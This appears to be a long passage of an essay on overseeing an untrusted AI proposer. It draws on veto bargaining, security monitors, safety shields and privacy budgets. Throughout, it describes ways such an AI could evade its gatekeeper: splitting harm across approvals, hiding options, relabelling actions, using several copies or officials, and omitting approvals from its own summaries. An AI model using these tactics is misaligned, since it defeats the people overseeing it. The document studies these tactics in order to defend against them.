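Unlimited reconsideration is dangerous for other gatekeepers. A short-sighted panel will keep approving the AI's proposals until it reaches w. A checker who sometimes approves a bad proposal by mistake, or who loses something with each refusal, is safer with a strict limit on the number of proposals.

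### Choosing the default

In the setter model, an official who set the default for parks at their own ideal of $10 million could refuse any other figure the AI proposed and still get that ideal. Choosing the default is harder when only the AI knows the right figure. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) showed that a well-chosen default can still make the right to refuse, on its own, surprisingly effective.

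Suppose the right sum for road repairs is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 million. The AI knows the sum and always wants to spend $20 million more. The official knows about this bias, sets the default at $80 million, and approves any proposal up to that amount but refuses anything higher. The AI then proposes the right sum plus $20 million if that comes to less than $80 million, and otherwise settles for $80 million.

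If the AI proposes $60 million, the official can infer that the right sum is $40 million. The official approves because the proposal is $20 million too high, while the default of $80 million would be $40 million too high. The AI has no reason to exaggerate, because it gets what it wants unless it wants more than $80 million. On average, spending misses the right sum by $16 million. It would miss by $20 million if the AI decided alone, and by $25 million if the official ignored the AI and always spent $50 million.

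A default of 50 would spoil this arrangement. A proposal of 60 would still reveal that the right sum was 40, but the official would now refuse it because 50 is closer to 40, so the AI would stop making such informative proposals. With a default of 90, the AI could get 90 whenever it wanted by proposing something the official was sure to refuse. The best default also depends on the AI's bias. If the AI wanted only $5 million too much, the best default would be 95.

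Mylovanov calls the general result the veto-power principle. Under the model's assumptions, an official with a veto and a suitable default can get the same outcome as by committing in advance to any list of permitted decisions and letting the AI choose from it. This holds unless the AI wants too much when the right figure is low and too little when it is high.

The official also has to give up the power to amend proposals. If the official could answer a proposal of 60 by spending 40, the AI would no longer propose 60 when the right sum was 40. With an efficient rule of this kind, extra discretion after a refusal leaves both sides worse off. Hu and Lei reach a related conclusion in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*. If the agent wants the same thing whatever the facts are, a veto is an optimal arrangement when the principal is more risk-averse than the agent about alternatives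 to the status quo.

The main obstacle is that the official must know the size and direction of the AI's bias, and a city that distrusts a proposer usually knows neither.

Many gatekeepers, such as voters in a referendum and legislators ratifying a treaty, can't set the default. Congress has more freedom. Mylovanov cites a 2006 appropriations bill that set aside $340 million for a visitor-tracking system but held back $160 million until congressional committees approved a spending plan, which made the default $180 million. In Britain, some delegated legislation needs Parliament's approval, while some takes effect unless Parliament objects within 40 days. Physical facts also limit the default, since no rule can make it a sound bridge if the old bridge is falling down.

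### Menus

A city could require the AI to offer several options instead of one. If the AI knows the official's preferences, this requirement achieves nothing by itself. An AI that would have proposed $20 million for parks can offer $20 million, $25 million and $30 million, and the official will choose $20 million.

A rule that treats every approved sum as a ceiling works better. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, point out that a bill authorising spending up to some amount in effect offers an executive every smaller amount too. If the parks official controls the actual spending, they can approve 20 and spend 10. The rule fails for projects that can't be scaled down, such as a bridge, and the AI may start to favour such projects.

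A proposer who doesn't know the official's ideal may offer a wide menu voluntarily. Let the default be 0 and the proposer's ideal 1, and let the official's ideal $v$ lie between them with probability density $1.5 - v$, so that low ideals are more likely. If the proposer's gain equals the policy it gets, its options compare as follows:

| What the proposer offers | Its average gain |
|---|---|
| Only 1 | 0.375 |
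| The best single offer, about 0.85 | 0.385 |
| Everything from 0 to 1 | 0.417 |

The proposer does best by offering the full menu, from which the official picks their ideal. But with the density $0.5 + v$, as in the earlier example of repeated offers, high ideals are more likely and the proposer does better by demanding 1.

Kartik and colleagues found that the proposer gives the official less choice when it has more reason to expect agreement. The usual advice on delegation is the opposite, to give more freedom to people whose aims are closer to one's own. The proposer offers a menu because it fears a refusal, so an official known to be agreeable will see fewer options. A city that wants wide menus should keep secret the figures its officials prefer.

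Requiring two proposals can help even an official who can't evaluate them. In the main example of *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, a change worth $x$ to the AI is worth $2 - x$ to the official. An official who can never evaluate changes should approve a single proposal only if the AI chose it from three or fewer. If the AI must instead submit two changes and the official picks one at random, the AI submits its two favourites, and the average $x$ of the picked change is half a point lower than with a single proposal. Approval is then worthwhile when the AI chose from up to six changes.

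But a menu of proposals can also make an official refuse whatever they can't evaluate. Suppose an official can evaluate proposals a quarter of the time and an AI has eight options. If the AI can submit only one proposal, it has to choose between a change that would survive scrutiny and a harmful one that might be approved without it. If it can submit two, it can include one of each. An official who can evaluate them picks the good one, but an official who can't might pick the harmful one and so refuses both. Approvals fall from about a third of cases to about a quarter. This leaves the AI worse off but the official slightly better off, because when the official can evaluate the proposals, a menu of two more often includes something worth approving.

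How wide the menu must be depends on the length of the AI's list. If the AI submits its favourite share $b$ of a long list, the average $x$ on the menu is

$$1 + \ln\frac{1}{b} .$$

This falls to 2, the official's break-even point, when $b = 1/e$, or about 37 percent. An AI with 100 options would have to submit at least 37. The old "rule of three" in US federal hiring had managers choose among three candidates, which was too few by this standard when the field was large. The government has since replaced it with a "rule of many".

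An untrusted AI can evade such a rule by hiding some of its options. If it has 100 options but discloses only 50, it can satisfy the 37 percent rule with its 19 favourites.

### Rival proposers

In the setter model, one proposer has a monopoly on proposals. Adding a second proposer helps the gatekeeper only if the two proposers want different things. Suppose two departments both want $30 million for parks, while the default is $0 and the official who approves the budget wants $10 million. If both departments offer $20 million, neither gains by offering $15 million, even without collusion, because it would win approval for a budget it likes less.

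A rival who wants no parks budget can beat an offer of 20 by offering 1, which is slightly closer to 10. The first department then has to reply with something like 18, and the two keep making offers closer to 10 until both offer 10.

In *Voting with Random Proposers*, Gersbach and Valkanova (2025) create this kind of rivalry by drawing a group member at random each round to propose a policy. The group votes on the proposal against the current default, and the winner of the last round takes effect. Policies vary along one dimension, and each member's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that members like a policy less the further it is from their ideal.

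Suppose the median member wants a budget of 10, the default is 4, and the lottery picks a member who wants 14. She could get 14 approved, but if the next proposer prefers low budgets, that person could replace 14 with 6, which the median member considers equally good. If she proposes 10, nobody can change the outcome afterwards. When low and high proposers are equally likely to come next, proposing 14 gives her an even chance of missing her ideal by 8 or getting it exactly, while proposing 10 misses it by 4 for certain. In the model, a miss of 8 is more than twice as bad for her as a miss of 4, so she proposes 10.

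At least half of the members reason this way in any round but the last. With six rounds, the chance that none of the first five proposers offers the median is therefore at most 1 in 32, so the group ends at the median policy with a probability above 96.8 percent. Two rounds are enough if opinion is fairly symmetrical. This protection, unlike those that rely on foresight, also works when voters are short-sighted.

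Collusion removes the threat that makes proposers moderate. If members who want high budgets control every proposal, the first can ask for 14 without fear. If a cartel instead makes 80 percent of the proposals and everyone else proposes 10, the chance that the cartel makes all of the first five is about 33 percent. The result also depends on single-peaked preferences along one dimension, and most city budgets have many dimensions. With several, there may be no policy that beats all the others, so proposers have no safe compromise to offer.

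In *Propose or Vote* (Gersbach 2025), each member chooses either to make a proposal or to vote. If the group has an odd number of members, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member proposes, and the proposal takes effect unopposed. Any other member who proposed would give up their vote without getting a better outcome.

An even number of members can produce a worse result. Suppose four members have ideals of −4, −3, 3 and 4, and the two at the extremes propose their own ideals. The other two split their votes, so a coin toss decides between −4 and 4. Neither proposer will withdraw, because the other's proposal would then win. Gersbach's remedy is to add an artificial voter when the number of members is even, and to hold a series of votes among all the proposals. The median outcome is then the only equilibrium.

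Letting others make proposals limits the proposer only if they can write workable ones. On a panel that exists because its members lack the time or skill to draft a budget, giving them the right to propose may change little.

### One subject at a time

Many US state constitutions limit a ballot initiative to one subject, which restricts bundling. The six district projects that short-sighted officials approved in pairs would all have failed in separate votes.

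A very strict version of the rule would even stop McKelvey's chains. Suppose each proposal may change only one line of the budget, and each official prefers budgets closer to their own ideal. A vote on parks then depends only on the officials' ideal figures for parks, and a change passes only if the official with the middle figure accepts it. Write $m_i$ for the middle figure on line $i$. If the officials are short-sighted, then after any number of votes

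$$|x_{T,i} - m_i| \le |x_{0,i} - m_i| .$$

No line can end up further from its middle figure than it began. A majority may still prefer the original budget to the final one, as with the clinic, the pool and the library. The rule is also impractical for a budget that must balance, since more money for parks has to come from another line.

Looser versions of the rule depend on what counts as a subject. Gilbert's *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* found that courts have decided thousands of cases without settling this, and argued that legal doctrine can't define the term. Sorting by topic would be harmful in the Eastside case, because a library branch and a bus route look like separate subjects, and the AI would have to split a plan that the official needs to see whole.

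Cooter and Gilbert would define subjects by what voters want. A court would ask whether voters' support for one part of an initiative depends on whether the other part becomes law, and would allow a single vote on both parts only if it does. The state grant and the unrelated software contract would need separate votes, while the bridge and its approach road could share one. *Reply to Hasen and Matsusaka* (Cooter and Gilbert, 2010) describes this test as precise and objective, but a court still has to find out what voters prefer.

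The test allows related matters to go together but doesn't require it, so the AI could still split the Eastside plan. A rule against splitting would have to require related matters to go together, and someone other than the AI would then have to notice that the bus route matters to the library's readers.

### Blocking or approving only one policy

A vote can also restrict a decision-maker without choosing the policy. In *Referenda and Partial Commitment in Policy-Making*, Heese (2026) asks how much such votes should restrict the decision-maker. In the basic model, many voters each have some evidence about which policy is best, and a principal makes the final choice. The voters and the principal would want the same policy if everyone knew the facts.

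Heese found that the best worst-case result comes from votes that barely restrict the principal. In one version, voters can block only the highest policy. In another, called a gateway referendum, they decide whether to abandon the status quo, and if they do, the principal picks the replacement. Italy's referendums to repeal a law work similarly.

Stricter rules can prevent the principal from using what it learns from the vote. Suppose the principal may choose a high policy only if more than 85 percent vote for it. Even when a high policy is right, perhaps only 60 percent of voters have evidence in its favour. The principal can infer from the result that a high policy is right, but the rule forbids choosing it. If voters can block only the highest policy, a mistaken vote does little harm, because the next highest is almost as good.

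For the same reason, the rule is weak against an untrusted proposer. If parks budgets come in steps of $1 million and the AI wants $30 million, it can still choose $29 million after a veto of the highest figure. A gateway vote gives the AI more power than the setter model does, since the AI can choose $30 million as soon as the official agrees to leave the default of $0. An official who foresees this has to refuse and go without a parks budget.

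## What can a gatekeeper enforce if it remembers past approvals?

A city can have its official keep a record of past approvals instead of changing the rules for making proposals. Computer scientists have studied how much such a record helps, because a lot of security software is a gatekeeper. A firewall or an operating system can't choose what a program tries to do, but can only allow or block each action. Computer scientists call such software a *monitor*, and the rule for which sequences of actions are acceptable a *policy*.

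A monitor could block every bad sequence by stopping everything, so a useful one must also let good sequences through. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) call these two requirements soundness and transparency. A sound monitor lets through only sequences that obey the policy, and a transparent one doesn't interfere with programs that already obey it.

### What a gatekeeper without memory can enforce

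A memoryless gatekeeper always gives the same answer to the same proposal, so its policy amounts to a list of banned proposals. If it would approve the Eastside closure and the bus cut separately, it will also approve them one after the other. To prevent the combination, it must ban all such closures or all such bus cuts.

The number of individually safe proposals that a memoryless gatekeeper must ban rises quickly with the number of possible proposals. Suppose the AI may propose to sell any of ten depots, and the city can spare one but not two. A memoryless gatekeeper has to choose one depot in advance and permanently ban the sale of the other nine. A gatekeeper that remembers past approvals can approve whichever sale the AI proposes first and refuse the rest.

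*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) orders monitors by what they remember, with memoryless monitors at the bottom. Fong proved that a monitor able to tell more histories apart can enforce more policies.

An official can sometimes see the effects of past approvals without keeping a file. If they read the current budget before each decision, they can see that the Eastside branch is no longer in it. But the budget doesn't show which facts the city has already published, so an official who protects the address of the women's shelter needs a list of past releases.

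### Security automata

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) describes a monitor with memory as a *security automaton*. It has a set of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each action it allows. If the rule gives no next state for an action, the monitor stops that action.

In Schneider's example, a program may read files and send messages, but may not send a message after it has read a file, since the message could contain what it read. Two states are enough:

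| Current state | Program tries to read a file | Program tries to send a message | Program tries anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read (start) | Allow, and move to "file read" | Allow, and stay | Allow, and stay |
| File read | Allow, and stay | Stop | Allow, and stay |

For each action, the monitor finds the row for its current state, allows or stops the action, and updates the state. The state is its only record of past actions, and it doesn't include which file the program read or how many messages the program sent beforehand.

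The Eastside rule needs three states: "neither", "branch closed" and "bus cut". From "neither", the official may approve either change and moves to the matching state. From then on, the official refuses the other change. This prevents the disaster, but the order of proposals still matters because whichever change the AI proposes first will pass. The AI therefore decides whether Eastside loses its branch or its bus.

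Schneider's monitor shuts down a program that attempts a forbidden action, whereas an official usually refuses the action and waits for the next proposal. Ligatti and colleagues use the term "suppression automaton" for a monitor that behaves like the official. They proved that it can enforce exactly the same policies as one that shuts the program down, if the program might attempt any sequence of actions and the monitor must let acceptable actions through at once.

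### Why refusal enforces only safety properties

The policies that both kinds of monitor can enforce are *safety properties*, which say that something bad never happens. Once a sequence of actions has broken such a rule, nothing that follows can repair it. Let $P$ be the set of acceptable sequences, and let $\sigma\tau$ be the sequence $\sigma$ followed by further actions $\tau$. For sequences that end, $P$ is a safety property if

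$$\sigma \notin P \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma\tau \notin P \ \text{ for every } \tau .$$

"No bus cut after the branch closes" is a safety property, but "Every branch closure is followed by a mobile library" is not, because a later mobile library can repair the breach caused by a closure. When the AI proposes the closure, a gatekeeper that can only approve or refuse has no good option. If it approves, the AI may never propose the mobile library. If it refuses, it blocks a plan that might have been acceptable. A better record of past approvals wouldn't help, because the gatekeeper needs to know what the AI will propose later.

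The official can enforce a stricter rule that requires the mobile library to come first. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, but may block sequences that the looser one allows. Here the drawback is small, because the city only has to run both services for a while.

Some policies are unenforceable for a different reason. Suppose the official releases the floor area of every city building except the shelter. Anyone who knows this can identify the shelter from a refusal, even though the refusal discloses no document. If the official refused all such requests, the same refusal would reveal nothing. Whether information leaks therefore depends on what the official would have done in other cases, which a record of actual decisions doesn't contain. Schneider concludes that a monitor of this kind can't enforce exactly the policy "no information leaks",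 only a stricter one, such as a ban on releasing any floor areas.

### What a gatekeeper gains by holding proposals back

Ligatti and colleagues also studied *edit automata*, monitors that can not only refuse a program's actions but also suppress them and insert others. These extra powers add a great deal if the monitor may delay actions. They add nothing if each acceptable action must go through before the program attempts the next one and the program might attempt any sequence.

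In one example, a customer who takes some apples must pay for the same number, before or after taking them. If the customer asks to take apples before paying, a monitor that can only allow or refuse requests has the same problem as the official with the branch closure. Allowing the request risks nonpayment, and refusing it blocks a customer who might have paid. An edit automaton holds the request back and, if the payment follows, releases both together.

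An edit automaton holds actions back until they form an acceptable sequence with those it has already released. This lets it enforce any policy on finite sequences. An official could similarly hold the branch closure until the AI proposes the mobile library, then approve both on the same day. An official who can't delay a decision can refuse the closure and ask for both in one proposal. A final vote on the whole budget works on the same principle.

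A gatekeeper can't delay some actions until it has seen the ones that follow. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives the example of an email whose reply determines what the program does next. The monitor can't just pretend to have sent the email, because the program needs the reply. Similarly, if the AI is negotiating with a bus company, the official has to decide on each offer before knowing where the negotiation will lead.

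Holding proposals back can also go on forever. Suppose every branch closure needs a replacement service, and the AI always proposes the next closure before the replacement for the previous one: close A, close B, replace A, close C, replace B, and so on. Every branch eventually gets its replacement, but after the first closure at least one replacement is always outstanding. An official who waits until none is outstanding would never release anything. If the order doesn't matter, the official can avoid this by releasing each closure together with its replacement.

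### How much to remember

A full record may be long, so it helps to know how much of it a given rule requires. Fong studied *shallow history automata*, which record the kinds of action they have allowed, but not in what order or how often.

This is not enough for some rules. Suppose an AI can change suppliers' bank details and propose payments to suppliers. The rule is that after any change, a clerk must check the supplier's details before the city pays that supplier again.

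| What has happened | What a shallow record contains | Should the next payment pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Change, then check | Change and check | Yes |
| Check, then change | Change and check | No |

The two records are identical, so the gatekeeper has to treat both cases alike. It either blocks a payment the clerk has cleared or allows a payment to an account nobody has checked.

Fong's proof uses a policy on four actions that allows only the sequences *abcd* and *badc*, and their beginnings. After the first two actions, the record contains *a* and *b* in both cases. A monitor that allows *c* after *ab* and *d* after *ba* must therefore allow both *c* and *d* after either, so it lets the forbidden sequence *abdc* through.

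Selective forgetting solves the payment problem. If the monitor erases any earlier check from its record whenever the details change, a payment can pass only if a check came after the last change. Fong found that forgetting lets a monitor enforce some additional policies, but not all those that a full history can. With two kinds of action, a shallow record has only four possible contents, but there are eight sequences of three actions, so some sequences must leave the same record, whatever the monitor forgets.

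Adding times to the entries removes the difference altogether, because a set of dated entries also shows their order.

### The Chinese Wall rule

A shallow record is enough to enforce several rules that organisations use. The best-known comes from finance, where an analyst with inside knowledge of one company must not advise its competitors. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned this into a rule for computer systems. They grouped files by company and grouped competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes.

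Write $y(o)$ for the company that file $o$ concerns and $x(o)$ for that company's class. An analyst may open $o$ if, for every file $o'$ they have opened before,

$$y(o) = y(o') \quad\text{or}\quad x(o) \neq x(o') .$$

In other words, the new file must concern the same company as the earlier one or a company in a different class. With one bank and two oil companies, the rule works like this:

| Analyst asks for a file on | Companies already in the record | Decision |
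|---|---|---|
| Oil Company A | None | Allow |
| Bank A | Oil Company A | Allow |
| Oil Company B | Oil Company A, Bank A | Refuse |
| Oil Company A again | Oil Company A, Bank A | Allow |

If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, the system would refuse Oil Company A instead. The order of requests affects the outcome, but the system doesn't have to store that order, because only one of the two oil companies can ever be in the record.

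A memoryless system would have to assign each analyst one oil company in advance. In Brewer and Nash's example, an analyst falls ill and management wants a colleague to take over one of the companies. The assignments don't show whether the colleague has already opened a competitor's file, so nobody can tell whether the change is safe.

The rule on opening files doesn't stop analysts from passing on what they read. Suppose one analyst works on Oil Company A and Bank A, and another on Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies something about Oil Company A into the bank's file, the second can read it, though neither has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore let analysts write to a company's file only if they can't read confidential files on any other company.

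Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, objected that an analyst who has read files on two companies could no longer write anything. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) addresses this by letting the conflict classes change as information spreads. Sandhu would apply the writing rule to each program rather than to the person. An analyst could log in to work on Bank A in the morning and on Oil Company A in the afternoon, and no program could reach both companies' files. This stops a malicious program from copying secrets across, but it doesn't stop a dishonest analyst, who could pass on secrets by telephone under any such rule.

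The rule on opening files, by contrast, has to apply to the person, whichever program they use. Brewer and Nash warn that if the system kept a separate record for each program, an analyst could open two competitors' files by using two programs. Similarly, if an AI runs as several copies and the official keeps a separate record for each, one copy can propose the branch closure and another the bus cut.

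### When refusal comes too late

Even a gatekeeper with a complete record of the past may refuse too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing has gone wrong yet.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes between actions a monitor can stop and events it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce the rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure, because it can stop a login. It can't enforce the rule that a delivery must follow each request within three time units, because it can't stop the clock if no delivery comes.

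Both rules are safety properties, so being a safety property isn't enough to make a rule enforceable. Basin and colleagues showed that every violation must also result from an action the monitor can stop. Suppose a city doesn't want any street closed for more than 30 days. The official approves a closure, and the AI never proposes to reopen the street. On the 31st day the closure breaks the rule, but the official has no proposal to refuse. The official had to prevent this at the start, by approving only closures that end automatically.

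### Computing where to stop

To refuse in time, a gatekeeper needs to know what can follow from each approval. Alshiekh and colleagues worked out how to calculate this for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their *shield* is a monitor that blocks dangerous actions during and after training. They compute it in advance from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The model must include every possible outcome, but it doesn't have to predict which one will occur.

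The calculation treats safety as a game against the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) calls a state safe if the controller has some strategy that keeps the system in safe states, whatever the environment does. To find the safe states, one first lists the states that already break the rule. One then adds every state from which the environment could force the system into a listed state, whatever the controller did, and repeats this step until the list stops growing. The states not on the list form the safe region.

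Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres a second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. Whenever the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

At 97 litres, opening the valve looks harmless, since the tank will hold at most 99 litres a second later. But the valve then has to stay open for two more seconds, and the tank may overflow. Working backwards in whole litres, and assuming the fastest inflow and no use, gives the dangerous levels:

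| Seconds the valve must still stay open | Levels at which an overflow may be unavoidable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 or more |
| 1 | 98 or more |
| 2 | 96 or more |
| 3 | 94 or more |

The shield therefore doesn't let the valve open above 93 litres. It also doesn't let the valve close below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again. Even this small problem produces a game with 602 states.

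Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice is guaranteed to prevent.

### What changes if the gatekeeper can only refuse

When the tank gets low, the shield makes the controller open the valve. An official who can only approve or refuse proposals can't do that, so the tank runs dry if the AI never proposes opening the valve.

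The safe region is therefore smaller for a gatekeeper than for a shield. An untrusted proposer may stop making useful proposals at any time, so a state is safe only if the gatekeeper could refuse everything from then on without breaking the rule. Before each approval, the official should ask whether the city could refuse every later proposal and still keep the rule. The city that laid off its permit clerks would have failed this test.

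Sometimes no state passes the test. A tank with a closed valve fails it at every level, since users will eventually empty it. The city then needs someone other than the AI who can open the valve. There can similarly be no possible shield for a system, and *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) deals with such cases.

All these guarantees depend on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues' calculation ignores anything the model rules out. The shield would allow the valve to open at 93 litres, but if the inflow reached 3 litres a second, the level could then rise to 102. A city has no comparable model of its own services. If it takes one from the AI, the AI can influence where the official starts to refuse.

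### Connections that the record doesn't show

A monitor recognises only the actions that its designers have described. Schneider notes that the policy "no message after reading a file" works only if the designers have found every way to send a message, including some "buried deep within the bowels" of the system.

An official has the same problem with the rule against cutting Eastside's bus. Suppose the AI proposes to move the route's drivers to another line. This isn't described in the file as a bus cut, but the bus still stops running. An untrusted proposer has a reason to look for such descriptions. The official could widen the rule to cover anything that affects the route, but would then also refuse many harmless changes to staffing and timetables.

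The record may also lack a detail that nobody thought important. In the shelter example, a log entry reading "list of rented buildings, released in March" is accurate, but the official can't tell from it in June that the list contained floor areas.

### Proposals that go to someone else

Schneider points out that several monitors together enforce all their policies if every action has to pass all of them. A city can therefore give several officials one simple rule each instead of giving one official a complicated rule.

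This fails if each official sees only some of the proposals, as when one rules on libraries and another on buses. Even if each keeps a perfect record, they need a shared one. Otherwise a proposer who can choose which official to ask will choose one who doesn't know about the earlier approval.

The proposer must also be unable to change the record of past approvals. Schneider likewise requires that a program be unable to change the record kept by the automaton that monitors it. A city fails to meet this requirement if its official relies on the AI to summarize past decisions, because the AI can leave out the branch closure.

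### Useful work that the record blocks

If a gatekeeper's rule takes past approvals into account, approving one proposal can make it refuse a useful one later. Programming systems show the trade-off. Java traditionally checks only the procedures still in progress when deciding whether to allow a sensitive operation. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann explain that unauthorised code that has already finished may still influence the operation. Checking the full history closes this gap but may also block authorised code.

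Brewer and Nash calculated that, under their rule, a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class, so five car makers require five analysts. It may need more, depending on what the analysts have already read. If all five have opened files on Oil Company A, none may work on Oil Company B.

An untrusted proposer could cause this deliberately. Suppose an AI proposes assignments, a manager approves each one, and the AI's goal is to leave Oil Company B without advice. The AI can propose a small task on Oil Company A for each of the five analysts. The manager approves them all because each assignment is harmless. The rule then bars all five analysts from working on Oil Company B. To prevent this, the manager would have to consider which future work each approval rules out, as well as what harm it might lead to.

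A city can recover some of the lost options by removing entries whose effects have ended. If the Eastside branch reopens, the official can delete the closure from the record and consider the bus cut again. Removing entries doesn't work for information, since an analyst can't unlearn a client's plans.

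## How can a gatekeeper limit harm that adds up over many approvals?

A record of past approvals lets an official refuse forbidden combinations, but harm can also build up when no combination is forbidden. Suppose again that an AI proposes thirty changes that each lower the quality of city services by 0.9, and the official objects only to harms above 1. The official can stop this by setting a budget $B$ for total harm. If $h_i$ is the harm done by the $i$-th approved change, the official approves change $t$ only if

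$$h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_t \le B .$$

With a budget of 5, the official approves five of the changes and refuses the sixth. The AI gains nothing by splitting the harm across several changes, because one change that does 4.5 of harm uses as much of the budget as five that do 0.9 each.

The budget fails if the official doesn't notice the harm, since thirty changes that look harmless use none of it. If the official's estimates are never more than 1 too low, the official can keep the true total from exceeding 5 by adding 1 to each estimate. But the city can then approve at most five changes, even if all of them are harmless. A budget also doesn't stop the Eastside plan, where neither change does any harm alone, so the official still needs a rule about combinations.

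The fullest theory of such budgets comes from *differential privacy*, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group while revealing little about any one member.

### How much one answer reveals

Suppose a city's addiction clinic keeps a list of its patients. An AI that plans health services proposes questions about the list, and an official decides which ones the city will answer. Even a number that seems safe to publish, such as how many patients live in Eastside, can reveal whether one resident is on the list if the reader already knows which of the others are.

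Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) uses the standard method for counts as its main example. In this method, the published count is off by $1/\varepsilon$ on average, where $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is a number that determines the size of the noise. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the count is typically off by about 10.

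The *privacy loss* $\varepsilon$ limits how much an answer can change anyone's mind about whether a particular person is on the list. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two lists that differ in one person's record, let $M$ be the noisy procedure, and let $S$ be any set of possible answers. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(x') \in S] .$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so one answer can raise the odds that the neighbour is a patient by at most 10.5 percent. Someone who thought the chance was 50 percent can become at most 52.5 percent sure. For $\varepsilon = 10$, the same person could become 99.995 percent sure.

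Noise alone doesn't protect against an AI that is allowed to ask the same question repeatedly, because the random errors average out. The mean of 10,000 noisy answers is usually within 0.2 of the true count. The city therefore needs to limit the total privacy loss.

### Adding up a hundred answers

The simplest way to find the total loss is to add up the losses from each answer. A hundred answers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each give a total of 10, which offers hardly any protection.

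This sum assumes that every answer points as strongly as possible in the same direction. In fact, the noise makes some answers point towards the truth and others away from it, so they partly cancel out. The *advanced composition* theorem uses this to give a smaller total for $k$ answers, in exchange for a small probability $\delta'$ that the true loss is larger:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = k\,\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \varepsilon \sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta')} .$$

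With $k = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta' = 10^{-6}$, the first term is 1.05 and the second is 5.26, so the total is about 6.3. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) gives a sharper version of the formula, which lowers the total to 5.8.

| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Simple addition | Advanced composition | Sharper version |
|---|---|---|---|
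| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 | 21.6 |

All three columns give valid limits, so the official can use whichever is lowest. Simple addition gives the lowest limit for a few answers, but the other two methods give much lower limits for many. Even a total of 6.3 could raise a 50 percent chance to 99.8 percent, so a city that wanted to answer a hundred questions would have to add more noise to each answer.

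Privacy losses partly cancel because the noise is random and the questioner can't control it. Most other harms don't cancel this way. Thirty cuts to library services all make the service worse, so the official has to add up the harm from each one.

### When the questioner decides as it goes

Both rules allow the AI to choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, but the usual advanced formula requires the city to fix the number of answers and the $\varepsilon$ of each beforehand. An analyst may want to stop early after finding something, or to use a larger $\varepsilon$ to get a more precise answer to a promising question.

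Rogers and colleagues showed that the formula can fail when the questioner has this freedom. In their proof, the questioner keeps track of how much the answers have revealed and stops as soon as the total exceeds the formula's figure for that number of answers. Similarly, after a thousand tosses of a fair coin, heads will be ahead by more than two standard deviations about 2 percent of the time. Someone who checks after every toss and can stop at any point will see such a lead much more often, and is certain to see one eventually if there is no limit on the number of tosses.

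Rogers and colleagues proposed two tools for this situation. A *privacy filter* starts with a fixed budget and halts the questions before the total loss exceeds it. A *privacy odometer* has no fixed budget and instead gives a running upper limit on the loss so far, which must hold at every moment with high probability. Adding up the loss from each question gives a valid limit for both tools, however the questioner behaves. With advanced composition, a filter can give a tighter limit than an odometer, because a questioner can stop when the odometer's running limit is most misleading but gains nothing by stopping early against a fixed budget. Rogers and colleagues proved that an odometer must therefore sometimes report a slightly higher loss than the advanced formula gives.

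Their filter had the right general form but was too cautious for practical use. Whitehouse and colleagues removed this cost. Their filter adds up the squares of the individual losses and halts before

$$\sqrt{2 \ln(1/\delta) \sum \varepsilon_i^2} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum \varepsilon_i^2$$

exceeds the budget. With a budget of 5 and $\delta$ at one in a million, it compares with simple addition as follows:

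| ε of each answer | Answers allowed by simple addition | Answers allowed by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 308 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 77 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 19 |

The questioner can mix answers of different precision and decide on each one along the way. Under the filter, an answer at 0.2 counts as much toward the limit as four at 0.1.

More exact accounting of privacy loss can be less safe. A single number such as $\varepsilon$ describes only the worst that an answer could reveal, whereas newer methods record the probability of every possible degree of loss. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that when a filter adds up these full records and checks the result against the budget, an adaptive questioner can exceed the budget even though every sequence of questions stays within it.

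In a simplified example, a questioner needs two points of information to identify a patient. The first question yields one point or none, with equal probability. The second question has a steady option, which always yields one point, and a risky option, which yields two points or none, with equal probability.

| Plan for the second question | Chance of identifying the patient |
|---|---|
| Always steady | 50% |
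| Always risky | 50% |
| Steady if the first question yielded a point, risky if not | 75% |

An official who checked the two fixed plans would put the risk at 50 percent. Regehr and colleagues proved that, apart from odd cases nobody uses in practice, exact accounting is safe for every budget only if all possible questions and their combinations can be ranked on a single scale from less to more revealing. The steady and risky questions can't be ranked, because which one is more useful depends on what the questioner already has.

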